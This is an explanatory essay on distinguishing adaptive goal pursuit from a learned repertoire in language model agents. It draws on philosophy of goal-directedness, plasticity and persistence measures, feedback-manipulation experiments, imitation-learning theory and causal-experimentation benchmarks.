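# Telling adaptive goal pursuit from a learned repertoire in language models

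## What plasticity is and how a language model could imitate it

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next. A language model agent is a program in which such a model chooses one action after another, such as running a command, opening a file or requesting a web page, to work toward a result that a user has asked for. Software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions, passes back the results and controls how much of the history the model receives.

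Suppose a user asks such an agent for a chart of last year's rainfall in Leeds. The agent requests the data file from a weather office's website, but the server returns an error because the file has moved. The agent then searches the site, finds a page of monthly tables, copies the twelve figures and draws the chart. Most people watching would conclude that the agent was pursuing the chart as a goal and found another way to produce it when the first failed, and they may be right. But many programmers have hit the same error and written about what they did next, so a system trained on their accounts could produce the same steps without pursuing a goal.

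### Plasticity and persistence

Biologists and philosophers faced a similar puzzle about animals and machines long before language models existed. The loosest idea they used was equifinality, a term from the embryologist Hans Driesch that the systems theorist Ludwig von Bertalanffy later took up. A system shows equifinality when it can reach the same end state in many different ways. Equifinality doesn't imply an aim, since quite different processes can produce similar landforms.

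From the 1940s on, several writers tried to specify what else an aim requires, partly because engineers had begun to build thermostats and homing weapons that seemed to have one. In *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, the biologist E. S. Russell (1945) wrote that one mark of such activity is that an organism reaches the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings. Sommerhoff required behaviour to change with respect to its target, and Braithwaite required movement toward the goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel's definitions, which Bedau sets out in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, are probably the clearest. Behaviour is plastic with respect to some outcome if the system can reach it by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to events that threaten to prevent the outcome.

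Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, use the stock example of a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship to illustrate both plasticity and persistence. The torpedo's behaviour is plastic because it finds a course to the ship whether the crew launches it from the south or the west. Its behaviour is persistent because, if a noisy pod of whales draws it off course, it turns back toward the ship once the whales have gone.

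Authors draw the line between plasticity and persistence in different places, and the rainfall agent is a borderline case. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, classes taking another path when one is blocked as persistence, whereas Nagel's phrase about alternative paths would make it plasticity. For software agents, it is more convenient to count any change of route as plasticity and to reserve persistence for returning to a course after a disturbance, as when an agent breaks off to answer an unrelated message and then goes back to the chart. Both words describe behaviour here, and plasticity does not refer to brains, as it does in neuroscience, or to a network's weights, as it does in machine learning.

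Counting routes also takes care. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield objected that any behaviour looks plastic if its starting points are described finely enough. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, illustrates the objection with a defective rat that finds the food in a maze from only one starting state. If a single molecule is shifted and the result is counted as a second starting state, the rat seems more versatile. Kodaj's answer is to describe the end state and the activity that leads to it at the same level of detail. The same problem arises with language models. An agent that repeats a failed download with one option changed has hardly found a new route, even though it has produced a new string of characters.

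### The ball in the bowl

A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it rolls back if pushed aside. By the definitions above, it is both plastic and persistent, but almost nobody thinks it has a goal. Philosophers call this the problem of overbreadth, meaning that the definition covers too much.

Nagel's remedy was to add the condition that the variables at work in a goal-directed system be independent of one another, which Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls somewhat obscure. Bedau finds a counterexample to each possible reading. If two independent variables are enough, then a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the local temperature alters the length of the band while gravity pulls on the bob. If the condition requires two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it qualifies. Nagel later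 required that the balance between disturbing and restoring forces come from the way the system is put together, as it does in a steam engine, which can't hold a steady speed if its governor is disconnected. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl meets this requirement too, because the bowl can't hold the marble without its sides. Bedau concludes that the approach fails because it tries to leave values out.

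In *Teleology*, Tugby asks why we shouldn't accept that the ball in the bowl is goal-directed, but to a lesser degree than a homing missile, since it copes only with the narrow range of circumstances inside the bowl. Kodaj denies that the ball is persistent at all. If barriers made the inside of the bowl resemble a maze, the ball would get stuck, while a hungry rat would go round the barriers or climb over them.

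Kodaj's reply seems the most useful of these for studying agents, because it replaces a dispute about definitions with a test we can run. But if a craftsman cut a groove past each barrier, the marble would roll to the bottom, and nobody would conclude that it had acquired a goal. So getting past obstacles is much weaker evidence of a goal if somebody, or some process, prepared a way past those particular obstacles beforehand.

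A single success can also fit more than one explanation. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) discusses a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat could be after a mouse or a bird. One could try to settle which by asking what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. Tugby argues that the obvious ways of turning this test into a definition run into counterexamples or become empty. An experimenter needs only the weaker point that one has to know how a system behaves in circumstances other than the ones it met. One can find this out with a perturbation, a change to the task or the environment that keeps the sought outcome the same. With the rainfall agent, one could delete the monthly tables too.

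Even a long series of perturbations only yields evidence about behaviour, while the dispute over agents is partly about what produces the behaviour. Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr had a similar argument earlier. Mayr held that an internal program makes a process goal-directed, and Nagel objected that people judge whether a process is goal-directed without ever seeing the program. Okasha points out that this objection confuses what makes something goal-directed with how anyone can tell. Behaviour may be the best evidence available and still not settle whether a process is goal-directed.

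### Measuring the two properties

Lee and McShea set the search for a definition aside and propose a number for each property. Persistence, on their account, is how much more often a thing moves toward the goal than it would by chance. The kind of perturbation doesn't matter to them, because after any perturbation the thing is simply somewhere, and one can watch where it goes from there. If it makes N moves, G of them toward the goal, and if a randomly moving thing in the same surroundings would move toward the goal with probability R, then persistence is

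P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

Something that moves along a line has R = 0.5, so eight good moves out of ten give P = 0.6, and five out of ten give P = 0. On a grid where only one of four possible moves leads closer to the goal, R is 0.25, and eight good moves out of ten give P ≈ 0.73. With this correction, a bacterium near the edge of a dish doesn't get a higher score just because most of its available moves lead toward the middle.

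Their measure of plasticity departs from Nagel's question of whether the system gets there at all. In one or two dimensions with no boundaries, even a random walk arrives eventually, so arrival proves little. They ask how quickly the path grows as the starting point moves further away. One takes the median path length for each starting distance, fits a straight line to the medians and reads off the slope S. Plasticity is then

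Q = 1/S.

A perfectly directed agent goes straight to its goal, so each extra unit of distance adds one unit to its path, and both S and Q equal 1. An agent that needs four extra steps for each extra unit of distance scores 0.25. Only the slope affects the score, so an agent that always wasted twenty steps before going straight to its goal would still score perfectly.

Lee and McShea tried the measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person feeling with one finger for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The bacteria had a persistence of about 0.04 along most of the channel, while the person's values ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances. The bacteria scored higher on plasticity, with 0.714 or 0.502, depending on where the finishing line lay, compared with 0.176 for the person over forty runs. The set-ups were too different for these figures to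 show that bacteria pursue their ends more flexibly than people do, and Lee and McShea make little of the comparison. They do conclude that persistence and plasticity don't always go together and that both are matters of degree.

They also insist that no score by itself makes a system goal-directed. They offer no cut-off, and they designed the measures for systems that people already agree to call goal-directed. A marble in thick oil would presumably score very well on both measures, because it would creep straight down the side of the bowl.

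Software agents pose further difficulties. One has to know where the goal is and how far each position is from it, and it isn't obvious what the distance is between a failed download and a finished chart. Lee and McShea also assume that the relation between the system and its surroundings stays stable, and they warn that the results are meaningless if the environment changes dramatically partway through. A route that closes in the middle of a task is such a change. Comparing an agent's success rate before and after a change is cruder but feasible.

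### How a language model acquires its moves

Training usually begins with a very large body of text, most of it written by people for other people. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next more probable. In symbols, the procedure adjusts the weights θ to minimize the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}; θ) over the whole text, where x_t is the token at position t.

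That formula has no term for tasks or goals, but a lot of text records people who have them. To predict the log of a debugging session well, for example, a model must give high probability to the sort of thing a programmer types after an error.

Developers then train the model further on demonstrations of good answers and completed tasks, produced by people or other models. This is imitation, and it uses the same procedure on more selective material. Developers also use reinforcement learning, either afterward or at the same time. The model attempts tasks in practice environments, such as programming problems with automatic tests. A checker scores each attempt, and the procedure makes the actions in successful attempts more probable. Reinforcement can strengthen ways of solving a task that no person ever wrote down, so a model's learned repertoire may well be larger than the one in human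 text.

After deployment, a model's weights θ normally stay fixed, but its context, the text it receives each time it produces output, changes. In an agent, the harness fills the context with the user's request, the actions so far and their results. If h_t is that history at step t, the model draws its next action from a probability distribution π(a | h_t; θ). When the server returns its error, θ stays the same, but h_t now includes the error, which changes the probabilities of the next actions. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model improves at a task through what its context contains. The improvement lasts only as long as the information stays in the context, unless the harness saves notes for later.

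So a model with fixed weights can respond to feedback, but its response may depend closely or only loosely on what the feedback contains. Two agents might both switch to the monthly tables after the error, one because the error showed that the file had moved, the other because tables usually come next after any failed download. If the server had required a password instead, the first agent might have done something different.

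### Two explanations of the same detour

One explanation is that the agent exercises control during the task. Some part of its processing tracks the outcome sought, detects that a route has failed, and uses information from the task so far to choose another. This does not require consciousness or a separate planning module, since the torpedo has neither.

The other explanation starts from the training text, in which people often describe trying again after something fails. Forum threads describe a failed installation and then the workaround that succeeded. Cookery writers explain what to use when there is no buttermilk, and characters in novels who are turned away at the front door go round to the kitchen. Quite often the next step is to ask someone for help. A model that has learned to continue such passages has already learned ways around the usual obstacles. It may produce a second attempt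 after a failure because second attempts follow failures in text.

The training text is so large that one can rarely be confident an everyday obstacle is missing from it, which makes it hard to judge which explanation is more plausible in a given case. On the other hand, probably no one has described this chart, this error and this page of tables together, so the agent cannot have copied the whole sequence. A defender of the second explanation will answer that the agent needed only a general pattern (if the file is missing, look for the same figures elsewhere on the site) and could fill in the details from the context. That version of the second explanation is rather similar to the first.

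Even when an agent has learned a move from others, something may still guide how it uses that move. People also learn workarounds from others. An agent might run through a fixed repertoire regardless of what has just failed, choose among learned moves based on the failure, or construct a move that training did not supply. It can even learn a habit of experimenting by imitation.

The answer matters most when an agent persistently does something it shouldn't, because it helps show whether the agent is pursuing a goal or has a malfunction that resembles pursuit. An agent pursuing a goal will probably look for another route when one is blocked, whereas a malfunction may be fixed by finding the faulty habit and training it away.

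Both explanations predict the detour through the monthly tables, so observing it doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ once the usual workarounds also fail and the only remaining way to get the rainfall figures depends on something the agent came across earlier in the same task.

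## A worked example with five known routes and one new one

The agent in this example is invented, and its probabilities are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. It has to chart last year's rainfall in Leeds, and it has learned five routes to the figures in training. The routes, with the probability that the agent tries each, are A, the data file on the weather office's website (0.40); B, the monthly tables on the same site (0.25); C, a university's climate archive (0.20); D, a saved copy in a web archive (0.10); and E, a local newspaper's yearly weather summary (0.05). Any route works if it is open, and the agent stops once it has the figures.

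### Drawing afresh and striking out

Suppose first that the agent has a fixed repertoire, so it chooses each try with the same five probabilities, whatever has just failed. If an experimenter blocks A, each try fails with probability 0.4, so the agent succeeds within n tries with probability 1 − 0.4^n. That gives 0.60 for one try, 0.84 for two and 0.936 for three. Given three tries, the agent gets past the obstacle more than nine times out of ten, although nothing in it responds to obstacles.

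Blocking only the most common route is therefore a weak test. If the experimenter blocks the four most common routes, the same agent succeeds within ten tries only about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10).

An agent could instead rule out each route that fails and draw from the rest in the same proportions as before. This is a very simple case of feedback-guided selection, which means choosing among learned routes based on what has just happened. If at least one of the five routes is open, the agent will succeed within five tries.

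| Open routes | Agent | 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries | 4 tries | 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, E | Fixed repertoire | 60% | 84% | 93.6% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| B, C, D, E | Strikes out failures | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| E only | Fixed repertoire | 5% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 18.5% | 22.6% |
| E only | Strikes out failures | 5% | 11.8% | 22.1% | 42.2% | 100% |

With only E open, the two agents look rather similar over three tries, and telling them apart that way would take hundreds of runs. Checking whether an agent repeats a route that just failed takes far fewer. After a failed first try, the fixed repertoire picks the same route again with probability (0.40² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.10²)/0.95, or about 29%, while the other agent never does. Ten runs without such a repeat would make a fixed repertoire an unlikely explanation, since it would produce that result only about 3%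 of the time.

Finally, the experimenter blocks all five routes and opens a sixth. At the start of each run, the agent sees a notice containing six random letters. Later it learns from a page that the rainfall file is now in a folder named after those letters. Both agents described so far fail however many tries they get, because the sixth route isn't on their list. Success requires route construction, which means using information gained during the task to produce a route that training did not supply.

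### Two questions that are easy to merge

Whether an agent's behaviour depends on feedback is a separate question from whether its route came from training. People usually merge the two when they contrast pursuing a goal with replaying what was learned. For example, a model may have learned the rule "if A fails, try B" from forum posts. Its switch to B is then learned, but it is also adaptive, because the model wouldn't have switched if A had worked.

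Even if the rule appears in the training text, the agent may still respond to what happens to it. Its reaction to a failure doesn't show that it could have managed without the rule. Falsifying or withholding feedback tests whether the agent's behaviour depends on that feedback. Testing whether the agent can go beyond its learned routes requires a situation where it needs a route that was not in its training.

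### False and withheld feedback

An agent that never repeats a failure may still be ignoring feedback and working down its list from A to E. To check for this, the experimenter can let the agent try A and then vary only the report. In some runs the experimenter reports that A failed, and in others only that the request was received. After either report, an agent working down its list moves on to B, and the agent with a fixed repertoire goes back to A 40% of the time. The agent that strikes out failures avoids A only after the report of failure.

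Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, ran a similar test on six language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan paired the same faulty command with a report of failure, a report of success or a neutral acknowledgement, and measured how likely the model was to write the command again. Recording the failure raised the average probability of the failed command, among four candidates, from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the model's tendency to copy the command's words from its context, since most of the effect also appeared with the neutral acknowledgement. The models responded to their history, but hardly at all to the part that described what had gone wrong. They are tiny by current standards, and Gumaan declines to extrapolate to larger ones.

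Unlike the invented agent's attempts, a real agent's attempts are also not independent draws. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models a failed attempt left in the context as raising the error rate of the next attempt. When Gumaan let one model with half a billion parameters act freely, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. (The closeness to 29% is a coincidence, because this model always took the most probable next token instead of drawing at random.) Deleting each failed step from the history raised the share of repeats to 80%, because the model then had the same context as before and took the same action.

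When the harness instead banned commands that had already failed, exact repeats fell to 8%, but the model solved 42% of its tasks, the same share as without the ban. A harness can therefore make a model behave rather like the agent that strikes out failures, even if the model gets no better at using feedback. When an agent avoids its past failures, we need to know whether the model or the harness is responsible. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports agents that stopped repeating an action without mentioning the repetition, so the model's written reasoning may not settle the question.

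Withholding feedback altogether gives a useful baseline. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) changed only what an agent's searches returned, keeping its prompt, available actions and harness the same. On 100 questions that required combining facts from several pages, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 65.8 out of 100 with faithful search results, 52.7 with none, and 2.8 with paragraphs from the wrong pages. GPT-4o could evidently answer many of the questions from what it had learned in training, so the drop to 2.8 shows that its behaviour depended on feedback and that it was poor at telling good feedback from bad.

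False feedback can even raise an agent's success rate. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated lockbox, a puzzle whose parts block one another in ways the solver must discover. They reversed the reported outcome of each action with a set probability. GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials when all reports were true. When 40% were false, it solved the puzzle in roughly two-thirds of trials, about 2.85 times as often, even though such reports are only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Zenkri and Brock link the improvement to fewer repeated sequences of actions. They used one puzzle, a model that is no longer current and thirty trials at each level of noise, so the exact figures may not replicate. But the result suggests that a change in success rate, in either direction, can show that an agent responds to feedback without showing that it uses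 the feedback well.

### Making sure a route is new

A route that never appears in many runs with nothing blocked may still be a learned route that the agent rarely takes. If the agent takes a learned route with probability 0.01, then 100 runs will miss it with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. It takes about 300 runs to bring that down to 5%, or about 3,000 if the route has probability 0.001.

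Even 3,000 runs may not be enough, because a failure can change the probabilities. A model may have learned from its training text to phone the weather office when everything else has failed. It would never phone in the baseline runs if A to E were open, but it might phone every time once all five were closed. The phone call would then look like something the model had invented.

A change can be new to the agent's strategy or new to its training. Blocking A is new to the strategy because it breaks the route the agent would normally take, but the training text may contain many examples of missing files. A change is new to training only if neither the training text nor later training environments contain it in recognisable form. Baseline runs can establish that a change is new to the strategy, but the test has to be designed to ensure that it is new to training.

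The random letters in the notice are an attempt at such a design. There are about 309 million possible combinations of six letters, so the agent is very unlikely to have memorised or guessed the folder's name. The experimenter can also remove the notice in some runs. If the agent still finds the folder, the name has leaked from somewhere else and the test is invalid.

A sceptic can again reply that the agent needed only a general pattern, since programmers routinely put folder names into web addresses. This seems right, and it makes the sixth route fairly weak evidence of construction. The evidence would be stronger if the agent also had to discover during the task how the pieces fit together. Newness comes in degrees, so a claim that a route is new should specify whether the particular actions or the general pattern was missing from training.

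### Scoring behaviour against a goal

One could also try to measure goal pursuit directly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. The paper represents the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and measures how well the hypothesis that the system is optimising U predicts its behaviour.

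To get predictions from U, they consider every level of success an agent could have, and for each level they take the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. When there is a single choice to make, these policies have the form

π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · U(a, s)),

where a is the action, s is the situation, and β sets how strongly the policy favours better outcomes. The score is the average log-probability that π_β gives to the agent's actual choices, minus the log-probability of a uniformly random guess, at whichever β makes it highest.

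In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50. A random guess has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69.

The score does not depend on how an agent achieves its expected utility, which is a problem for telling adaptive goal pursuit from a learned repertoire. MacDermott and colleagues show that the score's slope with respect to β equals the agent's expected utility minus the expected utility of π_β. At β = 0 the prediction is a random guess, so every agent scores zero. Two agents with the same expected utility in the same environments therefore start from the same score and have the same slope at every β, so they end with the same score.

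Suppose the rainfall agent gets one try and can choose among twenty actions, of which only A to E obtain the figures. When all five routes are open, the fixed repertoire always succeeds, and so does a controller that checks which routes are open before choosing one. The best prediction for either agent gives each of the five working actions a probability of 1/5, so both score log(1/5) − log(1/20) = log 4, or about 1.39.

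The score also depends on how many actions succeed. If all twenty actions worked, both agents would score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a similar point in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* with a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves. They use the example to help argue more broadly that no measure of goal-directedness is objective.

Adding a perturbation to the tests separates the two agents. If A is closed in half the runs and a notice announces it, the controller still always succeeds and scores about 1.50. The fixed repertoire ignores the notice, fails in 40% of the runs where A is closed, and scores about 0.75. But an agent that had only learned to take B whenever a notice announces that A is closed would also score 1.50. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the situations tested, and they leave extending it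 to interventions for future work.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object that measures of this kind equate goal-directedness with performance. They propose dividing an agent's improvement over random choice by the improvement it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. An unskilled agent can then get the maximum score by doing its best. This is a fairer measure of effort, but it doesn't show where the agent's routes came from.

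Behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can design the environments, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists strong assumptions that this requires. One is that the agent generalises perfectly to new environments, which we can't assume of an agent that may have learned only five routes.

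## Agents that learned to experiment by imitation alone

An agent that has learned only five routes is stuck when all five are closed. But people also leave records of how they look for routes, for example by changing something, watching what happens and acting on the result. An agent that learned this procedure from the records might find routes that appear in none of them.

### Why an imitator might only replay

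The argument against this possibility starts from the difference between watching and acting. Someone who watches a barometer for long enough can use it to predict storms, but they would have to push the needle up to find out whether doing so keeps a storm away. A model that learns by imitation only sees which actions people tend to take in which situations, so it can't test the effects of its own actions while it learns.

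Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, argued in 2018 that learning systems that only fit observed data can't reason about actions or experiments, whatever objective they optimise. Willig and colleagues called language models "causal parrots" because, in their view, the models repeat causal knowledge that people have already put into text. If that is right, a model trained only by imitation should fail to reason causally about any system whose workings nobody has described.

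Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that a passive learner can learn from interventions as well as observations, because a record of an experiment contains the result of an intervention even if the learner had no part in it. A learner trained passively may also be able to act once it is in use, when it needs to find out how a new system works.

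They turn this into a formal argument. Suppose a system has n variables, some of which affect others, and write do(X_i = x) for the action of setting X_i to x. An expert who meets an unfamiliar system sets every variable in turn and then takes the action that best serves the goal:

do(X_1 = x_1), …, do(X_n = x_n), then do(X_j = x*).

The first n actions follow the same pattern in every system, so a learner can copy them by rote. Doing so in a new system gives it the results of all the experiments it needs. The last action depends on those results and on the goal, and each recording gives one example of that dependence. Learning to choose the last action is then an ordinary prediction problem with no information missing.

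The argument assumes that each variable has an independent effect. If variables interact, the expert has to set them in combinations. The argument also shows only that success is possible in principle, since a network could still memorise the recordings without learning a general rule.

### Causal links that never appeared in training

Lampinen and colleagues trained a network only to predict the actions of an expert program. In each episode, five variables, A to E, affected one another in a new pattern, with new strengths and amounts of noise. The agent had five steps to set variables high or low. It was then told to make one of the variables as large as possible.

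In training, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, E depended mainly on D, and the best action was to set either D or a variable that acted through D. An agent that had learned only which variables the expert sets to raise E would therefore not have learned to choose D. The network's design also didn't treat the variables as interchangeable, so what it learned about other pairs didn't automatically carry over to D and E.

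The agent earned close to the maximum reward in the tests. Lampinen and colleagues checked whether it was using a shortcut, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value of E, or choosing the one that had changed E most and reversing its sign if necessary. They also tried two rules based on correlations. The agent's choices matched the optimal ones more often than they matched any of these rules. Even the first two shortcuts would have depended on feedback, though, because they use the results of the agent's own experiments.

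Agents that could only watch the variables before choosing did much worse than agents that could experiment, and agents with no exploration phase did worse still. The original training recordings covered 1,277 causal structures. With 428, the agent still coped with new structures to some extent, but with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of memorising its training episodes. Imitation can therefore produce something close to replay or a fairly general procedure, depending on how varied the recordings are. Agents trained on linear effects between variables also earned over 75% of the optimal reward when the effects were nonlinear.

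The agent's experiments in this task were not adaptive. The expert began with a random variable and worked through the rest in order, whatever it found, and the agent learned to do the same. Only the final choice depended on the results. Choosing D was therefore rather like finding the folder named after the six letters on the notice. In both cases, the individual action was familiar, but the agent had to learn during the task that it would work.

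A second version made exploration slightly harder. Only five of its ten variables mattered in any episode, and a signal marked which ones. Lampinen and colleagues kept some sets of five out of the training data. When the agent encountered these sets, it quickly learned to set each relevant variable once and leave the others alone. This shows that it could apply its procedure to a new set of variables, but it didn't have to work out which variables were relevant because the signal identified them.

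### Explanations and a prompted language model

In the next task, the agent saw a room as an image and had to pick up an object that was the odd one out in colour, shape or texture. Only one of these features counted in each episode, and the agent had to discover which. In three trial rounds, it could use a magic wand to change a feature of an object, making one object unique, and then pick that object up to see whether it earned a reward. In the final round, it had no wand, and different objects were unique in different ways.

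The agent handled combinations of features that it hadn't seen in training. It also handled a harder arrangement, in which changing one object made a different object unique. The training episodes used this arrangement for at most two of the three features, but the test used it for all three.

Agents learned much better when their training also required them to predict sentences explaining what each experiment had revealed, such as that shape was the feature that counted. In a related test, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. When no object was unique in all three, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those trained with explanations about texture chose by texture. Text written by people is full of such explanations, so it gives language models causal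 information that recordings of actions alone lack.

Lampinen and colleagues then tried Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next token. They described the objects in words and put four complete example games in its context. Only two of the three features ever mattered in those examples, and the test game depended on the third. Chinchilla could choose correctly only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

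This experiment is the most relevant to learned repertoires because it involved no reinforcement learning, but Chinchilla had considerable help. It picked its actions from short lists. For each condition, the experimenters drew up ten sets of examples and kept the one that worked best on the two familiar features. The player in the examples also tested colour, shape and texture in that order every time. When the examples were changed so that the player stopped testing as soon as it found the answer, Chinchilla did far worse with texture held out. Those examples never showed the player testing texture or failing twice in a row. Chinchilla could extend a procedure to a new answer, but it had trouble supplying a part of the procedure that the examples left out.

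### When a model takes its own guesses as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) gave a theoretical reason to expect imitators to fail at adapting. Suppose there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

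The model predicts the expert very well. It gives each box probability 1/2 of being chosen, and once the expert has chosen, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty. When the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random and again predicts a prize with certainty, because every choice in the recordings led to a prize. The true probability is 1/2, since the model's own choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

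One might hope that the frog would correct the mistake, but feedback isn't always strong enough. Their second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it with probability 0.6, and plays each of the others with probability 0.1. Write θ for the best machine, a for the machine played and o for the outcome. A model that treats its own plays like the expert's will update by

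P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

If the model plays machine 3 and loses, the choice multiplies the odds of machine 3 against any other by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while the loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds double. The model's probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 0.20 to 0.33 after a loss, and five straight losses on machine 3 would raise it to 0.89. The correct update leaves out the factor for the choice:

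P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

One loss then lowers the probability from 0.20 to about 0.08. Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty plays with each rule. With the first rule, the model settled on a wrong machine in two runs. In one of these, it played the same machine nineteen times and won five of its twenty plays. With the second rule, it tried more machines early on and mostly played the best one by the end.

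The same error can arise in text. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who write an author's name usually know it is right, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. A larger model trained on more text of the same kind would still make this error, because it comes from what the text leaves out. An agent that keeps returning to a failed command could be making the same mistake, although Gumaan's small models seem mostly to have been copying words.

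As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts looks on. At each step the expert reveals what he or she would do in the learner's position, and training raises the probability of that action. Because its own action still determines what happens next, the learner learns what to do after its own guesses, which are often wrong. Recordings can't replace the expert. If the learner opens box 1 and the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what comes next. A recording in which the expert opened box 1 won't do either, because the prize was in a different place in that recording.

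### Whether the two results conflict

Ortega and colleagues conclude that one can't, in general, train an adaptive imitator from an expert's recordings alone, yet Lampinen and colleagues seem to have trained one that way. The results are compatible because the experts differ in what they know. The factor that causes the problem, P(a | θ), carries information only if the expert's action depends on hidden facts. Lampinen's expert explored the causal graph in an order unrelated to its structure, so the factor was the same for every θ and cancelled out. Its final action did depend on the structure, but through experiments included in the recording. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the problem disappears if nothing relevant is hidden, and shrinks if the observations reveal enough.

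Whether an imitator learns to adapt therefore depends a lot on whether its teachers were finding things out or already knew them. Internet text includes both debugging logs, which show someone finding out the cause of a problem, and confident forum answers, which often show only what the writer already knew.

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people play maze games on 200 levels, either with the whole maze in view or with only their immediate surroundings visible, which forced them to explore. The learners trained on complete images in both cases, and those that copied the players with the limited view did better on new levels. A robot that had to fit pegs into holes showed the same pattern. In their theory, one part of the error on new tasks grows with √(I/m), where I is the amount of information about the task that the demonstrator uses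 and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving I therefore reduces that part as much as doubling m does. The result supports the idea that copying exploration works better than copying a polished solution, but it doesn't test Ortega's theory directly, because the learner here sees more than its teacher, the reverse of the case with the boxes.

An imitator can also learn to vary what it copies. Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Behavioral Exploration*, trained models to predict expert actions from a long history and a measure of how much those actions departed from it. In simulations and on real robots, the models could then pick expert behaviours they hadn't yet tried. They were choosing among learned behaviours, but the choice still depended on what they had done so far.

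Douglas and colleagues point out that imitators are also weak at plans that need several good moves in a row. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners will also start with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would always choose the two remaining diamonds if it started with one.

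Further training on the model's own games fixes this. Each round of imitating its own wins doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining also removes the self-delusions without needing an expert, and they confirmed the improvement with small models in simple games. Current language models get a lot of this kind of practice through reinforcement learning.

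### Experimenting in current models

For the same reason, current models can't show what imitation achieves alone, but they can show how far a learned habit of experimenting extends to unfamiliar systems. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) gave people and six language models a machine that some of four objects could switch on. The solver had to find those objects and work out whether any one of them was enough or the machine needed all of them together. GPT-5 solved all 24 trials where one object was enough and 22 of the 24 where all were needed, while the weakest model solved 11 and 1. Among people, 48 of 51 and 34 of 51 succeeded. There were only six different arrangements of objects for each rule, so the models' results cover less variety than the number of trials suggests.

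The models have more difficulty with rules that need several objects together, which resembles a known bias in adults. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work that found the same bias in language model agents. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that models solve such puzzles more often when they are less inclined to run tests that only confirm their current guess. The models may have learned people's bad habits of experimenting along with the good ones, but the shared bias doesn't prove that they did.

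Harder tasks show where the procedure fails. In *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an agent has fifteen experiments to repair a simulated production system with about 25 controls. The controls have realistic names but random causal roles, so knowledge from training is a poor guide. To succeed, the agent must identify the cause well enough and recommend a repair that recovers at least 90% of the possible improvement. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, and several models never did. Judged on repairs alone, Astra succeeded in 53% of cases, and a simple script that tested the controls most correlated with the output succeeded in 51%. But once agents had tried a repair that worked, they recommended it 95% of the time.

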